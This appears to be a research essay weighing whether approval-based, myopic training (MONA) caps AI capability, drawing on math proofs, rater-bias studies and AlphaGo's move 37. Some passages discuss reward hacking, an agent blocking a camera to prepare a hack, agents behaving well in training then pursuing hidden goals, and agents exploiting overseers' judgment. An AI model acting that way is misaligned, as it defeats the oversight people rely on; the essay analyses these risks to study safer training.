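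These results also shouldn't be counted as achievements of ordinary RL, because the published accounts don't explain what the model's training rewarded or how far back rewards were credited. They describe how OpenAI ran the model, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives 28 August as the date when training began. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes a researcher who credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" for an earlier model's success, but that is little evidence of how this one was trained. The results show that an AI can find things that experts had not found, but they don't show that an approval-trained AI would have missed them.

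### Checking a proof and choosing a direction

An overseer who checks a finished proof needs no foresight. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists on the Yang–Mills committee accepted a 1,147-page proof they did not claim to fully understand, because a computer had checked the logic and they had checked the statement of the theorem. MONA could use the same procedure. If an agent does all its thinking and writes the whole proof in a single step, the Lean check can supply the immediate reward. There are then no later rewards for MONA to cut off, so it loses nothing compared with ordinary RL. The agent can surpass its overseer by any margin, provided it sometimes finds a proof to learn from.

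An overseer needs foresight when the work takes many steps and each step has to be scored before the proof exists. Experts could sometimes do this well. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The article in Mint quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, as saying that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. An overseer with Witten's knowledge could have approved the direction in advance, and the agent would have done the labour.

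The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a harder case. It concerns the problem of deciding whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together, and it implies that the time needed to solve the hardest instances grows exponentially with their size. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that OpenAI's model found a faster method, with a public Lean proof, and that two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are examining the result. They stressed that their participation doesn't certify it. If the result holds, the model did something most experts thought impossible. An overseer who gave the search a one-in-a-thousand chance of success might still have approved it because the result would be so important, but that estimate would not have helped her decide which of a thousand possible first steps to reward.

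Mathematics is therefore a weak test of the ceiling. Mathematicians have made discoveries that nobody foresaw, but mathematics is also the field where an overseer can most easily do without foresight. Nothing like Lean can check a business strategy or a plan for governing a country. The reader who questioned Byrnes about pride suggested that people face the same difficulty, and that this may be why some of the most gifted choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy, where their work is harder for others to judge. Byrnes thought this was part of the explanation, but that some people also just love mathematics.

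### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether an overseer can still easily recognise good ideas when the agent knows far more about the project. Lindner's experience with research proposals suggests so, but he shares a field and much of his background knowledge with the students who write them. Byrnes imagines an overseer who comes to a long project from outside. One could test this by having overseers who have spent months on a project and overseers who are new to it score the same proposals, then comparing both sets of scores with how the proposals turned out.

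The two sides also expect powerful AI to do different kinds of work. The ceiling may be very high if an AI can deliver most valuable work as a finished product that someone can check, such as a proof. Byrnes's objections are much stronger if most valuable work consists of long sequences of actions in the world, each depending on what the agent learned from the last.

They also disagree about how much safety approval training would add. Byrnes accepts that it would stop developers from accidentally rewarding an agent for small, unnoticed grabs for power. But he thinks a capable agent would probably develop long-term goals anyway, because predicting an overseer's scores requires it to think about the future, and it may come to want some of what it expects. It could behave well throughout training and then pursue those goals when an opportunity came. Karnofsky agrees that this could happen,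 but he considers it noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes, which is the problem approval training addresses. He is more hopeful that removing the accidental rewards would be substantial progress. Byrnes regards the long-term goals as a massive problem that approval training leaves unsolved, so he would be giving up a great deal of capability for a small part of the safety he wants.

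## Does uncertainty make overseers mark down unfamiliar actions?

The capability ceiling depends partly on how an overseer scores a promising action that she can't evaluate with confidence. Uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether she raises or lowers the score. She might lower it because she expects most unfamiliar actions to disappoint, because she dislikes not knowing, or because she has decided to reward only what she understands. These reasons can all produce the same low score, but they have different downsides and remedies.

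### Three ways to arrive at a low score

Suppose a company's agent proposes to sell umbrellas from vending machines in hospitals, and the overseer at first thinks the plan is excellent. She also remembers that most unusual sales plans did poorly and that her first impressions are often wrong. Her best estimate then lies between her impression and the usual result for unusual plans. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards a prior, where the prior is what she expected before she looked at the plan. The less reliable her impression, the closer her estimate should be to the prior.

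She could also take off points for uncertainty, because her best estimate might be wrong. If two plans had the same expected profit, the one that was harder to predict would then get a lower score.

Finally, she could follow a rule of rewarding only what she understands. Caleb Biddulph, one of MONA's inventors, suggested in a comment under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues that raters should prefer many clear steps to one correct leap they can't follow. In his set-up, a human rater would see a problem, its intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and would choose the better step. AI debaters would argue for each side, for example by pointing out that an insightful-sounding step only rephrases something the agent wrote much earlier. A judge model would learn to imitate the rater, and its scores would become the approval. Because the rater can see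 the intended solution, she may be quite sure that a leap is correct and still have to mark it down if she can't follow it.

One way to tell the causes apart is to suppose there is strong evidence that a plan works but nobody can explain why. An overseer who was only shrinking her impression would raise her score almost to the level the evidence supported. A penalty for uncertainty would get smaller as she became surer, though it might not disappear. Biddulph's rule would still apply in full, because it requires an explanation and she doesn't have one.

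An overseer might mark down Filan's weird business plan, for which a simulator forecasts very good results, for any of these reasons. If nobody has tested the simulator on plans like this one, she is right to discount its forecast. If it has an excellent record on such plans and she still marks the plan down, she is applying a penalty or a rule. She also needs to check what the simulator is forecasting. Filan imagined an AI that makes a mildly toxic chemical which leaves its overseer woozy and pleased. Lindner replied that an overseer who watched a simulation of herself taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more sceptical than one who had already taken it. Her scepticism would be sound, because the forecast would show that she would approve of the chemical, not that it was good for her.

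### How much of the bias is sound inference?

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The overseer knows that a familiar action is worth 6. She believes that unfamiliar actions are worth 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and one of them looks to her like a 9. Her impressions contain errors, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is the inspection noise. If values and errors both follow bell curves, her best estimate is

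$$3 + \frac{2^2}{2^2 + \sigma^2}\,(9 - 3)$$

The fraction is the weight she gives to her impression. With inspection noise of 3, the weight is 4/13 and the estimate is 4.85, so she rates the unfamiliar action below the familiar one. With noise of 1, the weight is 4/5 and the estimate is 7.8, so she rates the unfamiliar action higher. She rates the two equally when the noise is 2.

Now suppose she also applies a penalty. After inspecting the action, she still has some uncertainty about its value, with a standard deviation of

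$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2\,\sigma^2}{2^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

When the noise is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.89. If she subtracts 2.5 standard deviations from her estimate, the score falls from 7.8 to 5.56, and the unfamiliar action loses again. It would win only if she inspected it still more carefully.

| Inspection noise | Best estimate | After the penalty | Familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.85 | 0.69 | 6 |
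| 1 | 7.80 | 5.56 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8.65 | 7.43 | 6 |

The overseer's refusal at a noise of 3 follows from sound inference. The unfamiliar action has about a 24% chance of being worth more than 6, so she will sometimes miss a better action, but she would do worse on average by choosing it. At a noise of 1, she refuses out of caution, even though the action has about a 98% chance of being better and each refusal loses her 1.8 points on average.

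Even the overseer who only makes sound inferences shows familiarity bias against the best unfamiliar actions. If an action is truly worth 9 and her noise is 3, she gives it 4.85 on average, which is less than she gives a familiar action worth 6. She overrates the worst unfamiliar actions, giving one worth 0 about 2.1 on average. These errors balance out across all unfamiliar actions, but only the first affects which action the agent is trained to prefer. The bad action would lose to the familiar one with either score, while the good action loses because it is underrated.

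About one in 15 unfamiliar actions in this example is worth more than 6. When the noise is 3, the overseer scores only about one in 290 unfamiliar actions above 6. When the noise is 1, she scores about one in 21 above 6, so inspecting more carefully recovers much of what she was missing. The penalty then cuts that share to fewer than one in 500.

These results depend heavily on her belief that unfamiliar actions average 3. Suppose she instead believes they average 7, perhaps because the company's old methods are out of date. With noise of 3, an unfamiliar action that looks like a 5 should then get about 6.4, so her uncertainty makes her prefer it to the familiar action even though it looks worse. Uncertainty pulls a score towards the prior average, so it lowers the score only when the action looks better than that average.

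The overseer's prior must also fit the proposals of this particular agent. An overseer who formed her expectations from the wild schemes of inexperienced colleagues might be unfair to a skilled agent. If the agent's unfamiliar proposals average 5 and the noise is 3, the one that looks like a 9 should be rated 6.2 and beat the familiar action. An overseer who still assumes an average of 3 will reject it. Her mistaken prior is a bias even if she thinks her judgement is statistically sound, and inspecting one proposal a little more closely may not correct it.

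The overseer's best estimate of an unfamiliar action's value should already include the risk that it goes disastrously wrong. A 2% chance of losing 100 points lowers the action's expected value by about 2 points, and deducting more for the same risk counts it twice. Any further penalty needs another reason, such as a possible loss from which the company could never recover, or doubts about whether the overseer has estimated her own uncertainty correctly.

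MONA's basic safety argument doesn't depend on a penalty for uncertainty. When an agent blocks a camera to prepare a hack, the overseer sees no benefit in the action, so her estimate of its value will be low even without a penalty. A penalty makes more difference to actions that look good, and it protects her only if such actions are often worse than they look.

### The opposite error

When someone picks the best-looking action from many, it is often worth less than it appears. Suppose an overseer ignores the prior and scores unfamiliar actions by her raw impressions. Their true values still average 3 and her noise is 3. If the agent finds ten such actions, the highest score will typically be about 8.5. Training will favour that action over the familiar one, which scores 6, but its true value will average only about 4.7. If the agent finds 100, the highest score will typically be about 12,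 and the true value of that action will average about 5.8, still slightly below the familiar action's 6.

Choosing the highest-scoring action selects for actions the overseer has overrated as well as for good ones, a problem decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. She judges the familiar action accurately, so it can't win by being overrated. An overseer who chooses by her raw impressions will therefore tend to favour unfamiliar actions, the reverse of familiarity bias.

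Shrinkage corrects this error. If she shrinks the 8.5 towards 3, she gets about 4.7, which is what the action will be worth on average, so she keeps the familiar one. An overseer who tried to raise the ceiling by no longer marking down unfamiliar actions could make the agent worse.

A mediocre judge can still gain by picking her favourite from 100 research proposals, as long as she is about equally unsure of them all. Shrinking her estimates wouldn't change the proposals' order, and the winner would still be better than average, though by less than she thought. The curse harms her choices when she compares actions she can barely judge with actions she knows well.

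In their camera experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with perfectly accurate approval, calculated from the behaviour of an agent that didn't hack, and added increasing amounts of random noise. As the noise grew, the MONA agent did the task less consistently. With a lot of noise, the agent could still perform well without hacking, but only if it took rewards from some later steps into account. The noise was unrelated to how familiar an action was, so the results show that poor foresight lowers performance but don't measure familiarity bias.

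Random noise may also be a poor model of a human overseer's errors. An agent tries similar actions many times in training, so errors caused by her mood on a given day will partly cancel out, but the misjudgements she makes every time won't, and the agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose she tests her judgement on the agent's early proposals and finds that her noise is 1. After long training, the agent may have learned to write proposals that appeal to her weaknesses. Her impressions would then be much less reliable than she thinks, so she would shrink them too little.

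This is a better reason for adding a penalty than the general danger of unfamiliar actions. It also applies to familiar-looking actions, since an agent can learn to make a poor plan look routine. The penalty should therefore depend on how hard the agent has searched for high scores, as well as on how unfamiliar the action looks. Nobody has established how large the penalty should be.

### Do raters prefer typical text?

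Studies of how people rate text provide some evidence on familiarity bias in practice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters prefer answers that sound typical. They measured typicality with base models, which are language models trained to predict text and not yet tuned to please users. An answer is more typical if a base model gives it a higher probability, averaged over its words. They then assumed that a rater's score has the form

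$$\text{score} = \text{true usefulness} + \alpha \times \text{typicality} + \text{noise}$$

A positive $\alpha$ means that, of two equally useful answers, raters tend to prefer the more typical one.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that human raters scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score, and $\alpha$ was 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, $\alpha$ fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

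This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but some of the effect may not be bias. Matching answers on correctness doesn't remove differences in clarity or organisation, and an answer written in the usual way may really be easier to use.

The study also doesn't show that uncertainty causes the preference. Zhang and colleagues explain it with findings from psychology that people like things they have seen before and tend to believe text that is easy to process. A rater could be sure about both answers and still prefer the typical one. That would be a matter of taste, separate from the three causes above, and more evidence about the answers might not change it. Researchers could test for a link with uncertainty by checking whether the preference is stronger on questions where raters disagree or say they are unsure.

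Psychologists have also found that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. This could produce familiarity bias in a way the numerical example leaves out. In that example, the overseer knows that the familiar action is worth 6. A real overseer may only assume this, like the manager who has run the same advertising campaign for twenty years without knowing what it brings in. Such an overseer might score the unfamiliar action fairly but overrate the familiar one, and so prefer it.

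The HelpSteer result transfers only partly to approval training. The raters judged finished answers, whereas an overseer has to predict what an action will lead to. A preference for typical wording is also different from a preference for typical plans. An agent can describe a bizarre plan in ordinary sentences, and it may learn to do so if its overseer shares the raters' tastes. The preference for typical wording would matter more when the action is itself a piece of writing, such as an advertisement or a legal argument. It could then make the agent's work more conventional, especially if training also penalizes the agent for departing from its starting model.

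Even in writing, this outcome isn't certain. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that preference training can favour conventional responses, and that collecting more preference data doesn't cure this. But it also reports that some models, on some data, produce text more varied than the writing they are supposed to match. A bias in the scores therefore isn't enough to predict how narrow the resulting agent will be.

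### Do model judges share the preference?

In many proposals the overseer is another AI model, so it matters whether models have the same preference. Zhang and colleagues also compared four more datasets with five smaller base models. Using 2,500 pairs of answers from each dataset, they checked how often the base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer. The rates were 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. The preferences came from human raters in two of the datasets, a mixture of sources in a third, and GPT-4 in the fourth, UltraFeedback.

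This suggests that at least one model judge prefers probable text. The psychological explanation can't apply to GPT-4 in the same way, although it may have learned the preference from human writing or from training on human ratings. However, this comparison didn't match the answers for correctness. If correct answers also tend to be more probable, a judge with no bias towards typical text would still choose the more probable answer more than half the time. The GPT-4 result is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the HelpSteer result.

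Model judges may also give too little weight to novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that, compared with expert reviewers, language models reviewing papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. A judge like this might give a strange but valid idea the same score as a routine valid one. This differs from familiarity bias because the strange idea isn't marked down. But if its novelty makes it much more valuable, the score won't reflect that, and the agent will have no particular reason to propose more ideas like it.

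The reviewing result is closer to approval training than the text preferences are, since a reviewer has to assess the substance of a project. But reviewers see finished papers with results, while an AI overseer scoring a research agent's next step would have to judge it before there were any results. According to the same 2026 paper, model judges vary a lot between tasks and need checking against human ratings, so a judge's behaviour on papers may not carry over to plans.

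### Experts who overrated the new ideas

In the study closest to approval training, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had experts score research ideas, had other researchers carry them out, and compared the scores from before and after. The ideas covered seven topics in language-model research, such as bias, coding and safety. Human experts wrote some of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, wrote the rest. The team randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas to 43 researchers, who weren't told which were which. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the central method.

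Then 58 expert reviewers scored the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| What reviewers scored | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
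| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the work began, the experts thought the AI ideas were more novel and expected them to be more effective. Afterwards, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores had fallen by nearly 2 points, while the human ideas' scores had hardly changed. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. They also ended slightly lower, but this reversal is uncertain because it is statistically significant for most measures when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not when each project counts once.

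These experts overrated the more novel group of ideas instead of marking it down, as someone who trusted raw impressions would. The way the AI ideas were produced may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Such a tournament would tend to pick ideas that the human reviewers would overrate, an example of the optimizer's curse, but only if the ranking system and the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

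A simpler possible explanation is that the AI ideas sounded better than they were, whether or not a tournament selected them. Si and colleagues found that once reviewers could see the experiments, they considered more factors and noticed weaknesses in the AI ideas that they had overlooked before.

The study compared ideas by their source, not by how familiar they were to the reviewers, so it doesn't show that overseers in general favour the unfamiliar. Something else about the AI ideas could explain their high scores. Researchers also usually regard novelty as a merit, and the review form included a novelty score. An overseer of a payments system would have no such reason to like a new way of moving money. The result applies best to agents that propose research, although a newer model's ideas might hold up better than those of a 2024 model.

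The scores are also evidence of inspection noise. The average score for the human ideas' effectiveness was almost the same before and after the work, but experts were poor at predicting which individual ideas would succeed. Si and colleagues found that the correlation between an idea's earlier and later scores was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas.

In the numerical example, the correlation between an action's apparent and true value is about 0.55 when inspection noise is 3 and about 0.89 when it is 1. The reviewers seem closer to the overseer with noise of 3, and may be noisier still. The later scores contain errors too, so the reviewers probably predicted a project's real merit somewhat better than the correlation suggests. Even so, an overseer who judges research ideas with this much noise should shrink her impressions a lot toward the average, and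 a sound estimate will often rank a brilliant unfamiliar idea below a decent familiar one.

This is a problem for Lindner's argument about judging research proposals. If an overseer's scores correlate only 0.1 with true quality, the proposal she scores highest out of 100 will be about 0.25 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.25 if the correlation is 0.5. The agent can still improve, but far more slowly, and it may improve mainly at proposing ideas that sound exciting.

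## Go as a test: could overseers have approved move 37?

Go is one of the few fields with a record of how experts reacted to a machine's discovery before they knew how it would turn out. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capturing stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

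AlphaGo played move 37 as Black in the second game. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report that describes the position. AlphaGo left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and played elsewhere, next to a single white stone on the fourth line from the edge. It placed its own stone diagonally beside the white one, on the fifth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. Players often use it against a stone on the third line. Traditional teaching held that it gave away too much against a stone on the fourth line, because White gets solid territory along the side while Black gets only influence over the centre, which is hard to value.

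### Where the 1-in-10,000 figure comes from

According to Google's *AlphaGo*, the program's designers first trained a neural network to imitate human experts, using 30 million moves from their games, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. They then improved the program by having its networks play thousands of games against each other and reinforcing what led to wins. A second network, the value network, learned from self-play to predict the winner from any position.

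During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a search through possible continuations. In simplified form, the search explored whichever move $a$ had the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{P(a)}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result of the continuations explored so far, $P(a)$ is the probability that a human would play the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus that favours human-looking moves at first, but shrinks for each move as the search tries it more. A move with $P = 0.3$ that the search has tried 2,999 times gets the same bonus as an untried move with $P = 0.0001$. The search therefore rarely tries an unlikely move unless its results are very good. Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high value in the search to overcome its low human probability.

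The best source for that probability is Google's post after the match, which puts the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". The figure presumably comes from the network that imitated people. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the original training data began with games by strong amateurs on internet servers, so "a human" here may mean someone well below Lee's level.

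The 1-in-10,000 figure is also less extreme than it sounds. A Go position often has more than 200 legal moves, most of which nobody would seriously consider. If 100 of them each had a 1-in-10,000 chance, a human would play one of them about once every 100 turns, or roughly once a game. Move 37 was unusual because it was both improbable and good. Lee played such a move two games later. His move 78 helped him win game 4, and Google gives it the same 1-in-10,000 chance.

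The figure measures how likely a person is to choose the move, not how she would score it after seeing it. An agent trained only to imitate people would almost never play move 37, but an approval-trained agent might if it happened to try the move during training and the overseer scored it above the alternatives.

### What the players made of it

Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They write that the move first looked like a blunder and that players understood its brilliance only after the game.

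Filan, who follows computer Go closely, disagrees with part of this account. He points out that Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played the move. On the video, Lee comes back, sees the stone and starts thinking hard, and he doesn't look as if he thinks his opponent has made a foolish mistake. Filan's impression is that the commentators found the move unusual but more or less understood it after looking at it.

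Reports from the time are mixed. One of the English-language commentators called the move very strange, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. According to the Wired report that Snell quotes, the commentators couldn't even begin to evaluate it. Fan Hui, the European champion, called it "not a human move", but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with AlphaGo's earlier moves. He was an unusually receptive judge, having lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and advised its developers since then. A poster in a forum thread, *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, passes on a rumour that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, which may have been this one.

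By the end of the day, at least one observer could explain what the move did. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, describes how it made two odd earlier moves work. At move 13 AlphaGo had played elsewhere when professionals would have extended along the bottom, and at move 15 it had made a threat that players usually save for much later. After move 37, AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. But Kierulf wrote this after AlphaGo had won and after he had watched two professional commentaries. An overseer scoring the move in advance would have had neither the result nor the commentaries. Lee's praise also came later. DeepMind quotes him as saying that the move changed his mind about AlphaGo being merely a machine.

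Filan is probably right that top players would not have scored move 37 as a blunder after a few minutes' thought. But an approval-trained agent would learn the move only if its overseers rated it above the alternatives. If a professional thinks Black wins 52% of the time after the usual extension and 50% after the shoulder hit at move 37, she doesn't consider the shoulder hit a blunder, but training will still favour the extension. Filan says the commentators didn't see why move 37 had to be the best move and stayed somewhat sceptical.

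They were also judging a program that had beaten Lee the day before, and would probably have thought less of the same move from a half-trained one. An overseer who trains a Go agent from scratch sees thousands of odd moves, nearly all of them bad, so sound shrinkage would make her mark down the next one.

Kierulf's account raises a difficulty that the debate about move 37 leaves out. If an overseer had rejected the odd moves 13 and 15, the agent would have learned to play differently long before move 37, and the position in which the shoulder hit was brilliant might never have come up.

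### How good was it?

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later and stronger program, would also have played move 37, but only after exchanging one more pair of moves. Filan also says that current engines rate the move as correct, though this isn't true of all of AlphaGo's weird moves.

Even if a move is agreed to be the best, it may be only slightly better than the second-best. If the usual extension would have lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning by only one or two percentage points, an agent that missed move 37 would hardly be weaker. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, move 37 did not win the game by itself, and one expert commentary had Lee ahead at times afterwards.

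AlphaGo's advantage may have come mostly from moves that nobody remembers. A player makes about 100 moves in a typical game. If AlphaGo gained a tenth of a point on Lee with each move, it would finish ten points ahead, a comfortable win at this level. An overseer who can't see differences that small could hold an agent back even if she approved every famous move.

Some evidence suggests that professionals couldn't have approved move 37. The American Go E-Journal reports that the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead in game 2, while Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said AlphaGo's estimate favoured it from the middle of the game. In the forum thread, a viewer who joined around move 150 heard a top-ranked professional say that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps one missed chance to start a fight. If the professional was right that there were no visible mistakes,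 Lee lost through errors too small for an expert to notice.

### Openings that take ten moves to understand

Filan thinks some opening moves that Go programs introduced are much better examples than move 37 of what approval might miss. Players had studied openings for centuries, and some of their beliefs turned out to be wrong.

Filan describes how a player comes to accept such a move. It looks bad at first because she can see a strong reply. But the program answers her reply with a move she hadn't considered, and the same thing happens twice more. About ten moves later she realises that her reply wasn't strong, so the original move was better than she thought. He says that looking ahead ten moves, which isn't far in a game of about 200, often corrects the misjudgement.

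However, ten moves of look-ahead help only if the overseer looks at the right ten moves. Suppose she analyses the position by herself and has a one-in-five chance of finding each of the program's three surprising answers. She will find all three less than 1% of the time, and otherwise she will conclude that the opening move is bad. She would do far better if the program showed her its answers and she tried to refute them.

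The three-three invasion shows how a long sequence of this kind can hide why a move works. A player puts a stone in a corner, on the third line from each edge, underneath an opposing stone. Teachers used to warn against doing this early, because the invader gets a small corner and the opponent gets a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Some versions of AlphaGo often played the move. *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (Nextgov, 2017) reports that professionals were trying it in tournaments without fully understanding why it worked. They weren't yet winning consistently with it, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow it up.

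If so, the invasion was good for AlphaGo but perhaps not for a professional who had to continue the game by herself. The sacrifice whose follow-up the chess expert would miss is a similar case. To approve the invasion, the professional would have to trust the agent to find replies she hasn't seen.

Some strange opening moves demand less of an overseer. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan Hui comments on a game that AlphaGo played against itself. He says that one white move looks like a misprint and that professionals would consider one of Black's early moves soft, meaning too passive. But when he asked Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang about another odd exchange at the start, they told him it was unusual but lost nothing. These two top players could quickly see that the exchange was harmless, so an overseer like them would at least not have trained the agent to avoid it.

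### Which overseer?

In the interview, Filan and Lindner's answer about move 37 depends on who the overseer is. Filan is confident that a 5-dan amateur, a good club player but far below professional level, would not rate the move highly. Lindner also expects a low score from a value function that represents a human expert, because the move is so different from what people play. Filan thinks a top professional in March 2016 might have rated it highly. The reactions to the game support a score close to that of the ordinary moves, but it is hard to say whether it would be higher or lower.

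A professional with time and a study board would have a better chance. Fan Hui started to see the point of move 37 within seconds. An overseer with an hour to try out continuations and ask the agent what it intends to play next could probably work out most of what Kierulf described. MONA allows this because she would be examining possible continuations without waiting to see who wins the real game. She would still need to study the usual moves just as carefully and compare the results.

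Lindner suggested going further, with a team of experts who debate the move. In a match DeepMind held in 2017, five top Chinese professionals played AlphaGo together, with a study board for discussing variations, and lost by resignation, according to the American Go E-Journal. Evidently, five experts who pool their ideas can't match AlphaGo at finding moves. But an overseer has to recognise that AlphaGo's move is better than their own when shown both, and the match didn't test whether the professionals could do that. They were also playing a newer version of the program, in a light-hearted mood.

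The E-Journal describes the team's style as very balanced, which hints at a possible weakness of committees. Suppose three experts each give an ordinary move a score of 52. Two give a strange move 40, and the third, who sees its point, gives it 70. The strange move averages 50 and loses. If the experts discuss the moves first, the third can show the variation on the board and change the others' minds. A team that debates before scoring should therefore do better than one that averages separate scores, especially in Go, where an expert can demonstrate her point in a few moves.

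### The strange moves of game 4

AlphaGo also played strange moves that were bad. It was leading in game 4 until Lee played move 78, which many professionals called a "divine move". Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) identifies AlphaGo's reply, move 79, as a mistake. Hassabis said that the program's estimate of its chances fell only around move 87. TechYes' *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* reports that the moves that followed baffled the commentators again.

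Three days before game 4, a sensible viewer might have concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's strange moves deserve the benefit of the doubt. An overseer who applied that rule to game 4 would have approved a series of errors that familiarity bias would have led her to reject. Training on her scores would have taught the agent to make more of these errors.

An overseer could do better by looking for a refutation, which can separate good strange moves from bad ones that look the same at first glance. According to Mile Gu, a physicist quoted by 9to5Google, AlphaGo played oddly when it was losing because it maximized its chance of winning. Once every reasonable move probably led to a loss, it chose moves that would turn the game around unless the opponent found exactly the right reply. Lee would find that reply, so these moves only made AlphaGo's position worse. An overseer can reject such a move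 by finding the reply herself, which often takes only a move or two of look-ahead. People who very much wanted to find such a reply to move 37 studied it for a long time and found none.

Analysis would have helped less with the mistake at move 79. AlphaGo's search missed it, and an overseer who relied on the program for the important variations would have missed it too.

Lee's move 78 also raises doubts about human judgment. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, later reported that the team had fixed the problem and that the improved program would answer the move correctly and keep its lead. If that's right, move 78 was an excellent practical try that should not have worked. The professionals who called it divine had seen it succeed, and it is easy to admire a strange move that has just won a game. An overseer who scores moves before the result is known avoids this particular error.

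Even the people who built AlphaGo were unsure how to classify some of its moves. In its account of the match, Google mentions an early AlphaGo move in game 5 that looked like a mistake but may have been creative. Fan Hui reports in *Challenge Match* that the veteran professional Nie Weiping analysed the game and found AlphaGo's judgement of the opening correct.

### Can experts learn to see it?

An overseer's judgment of Go moves can change from what it was in March 2016. DeepMind (2017) reports that after the match, players of all levels began trying new moves and re-examining centuries of inherited knowledge. Zhou Ruiyang told the company that no move now felt impossible.

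Two studies in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* measured this kind of learning. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong program to judge professional Go moves from before and after superhuman programs appeared. Players made better decisions afterwards. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good play. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) extracted ideas from a chess program's internal workings and looked for ones that were new to people but teachable. Top grandmasters studied example positions with the program's moves and then did better on new positions involving the same ideas.

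Schut's experiment tests something closer to the skill an overseer needs, because the grandmasters had to apply an idea to positions they hadn't seen. Very few grandmasters took part, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The Go study covers far more players, but players can improve without always getting better at judging moves. For example, a professional can copy an opening from a program without being able to say when it works, as many did with the three-three invasion.

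Both results suggest that some of the ceiling comes from gaps in experts' knowledge that they can fill. But the experts learned from programs that had already gone beyond human understanding by training on the outcomes of games. An agent that depended on human approval from the start would not have produced those examples. It might still have surprised its overseers in small ways, and they might have learned enough from each surprise to approve the next, though progress would probably have been slower.

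### Filan's experiment

As a direct test, Filan proposed training a Go agent with approval supplied by the value function of a model about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, then seeing how far beyond 5-dan the agent gets. He suggested using an online program of the right strength instead of a person, and perhaps giving it some look-ahead. Lindner called it a great proposal. They agreed that someone outside DeepMind could run the test with open-source versions of AlphaGo, though Filan warned that it needs a lot of computing power.

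A Go move earns no reward until the game is decided, so almost all the guidance would come from the amateur's value function. That function has to stay fixed, because if the researchers replaced it every week with one calculated from the improved agent's results, they would be running ordinary RL, only more slowly.

By Theorem C.4, the agent should play at least as well as the amateur if the value function is accurate. The interesting question is how much better it gets, and a rating scale can measure that. On the Elo scale, which many Go servers use in some form, a player with a lead of $d$ points should win a fraction

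$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of games, so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76%.

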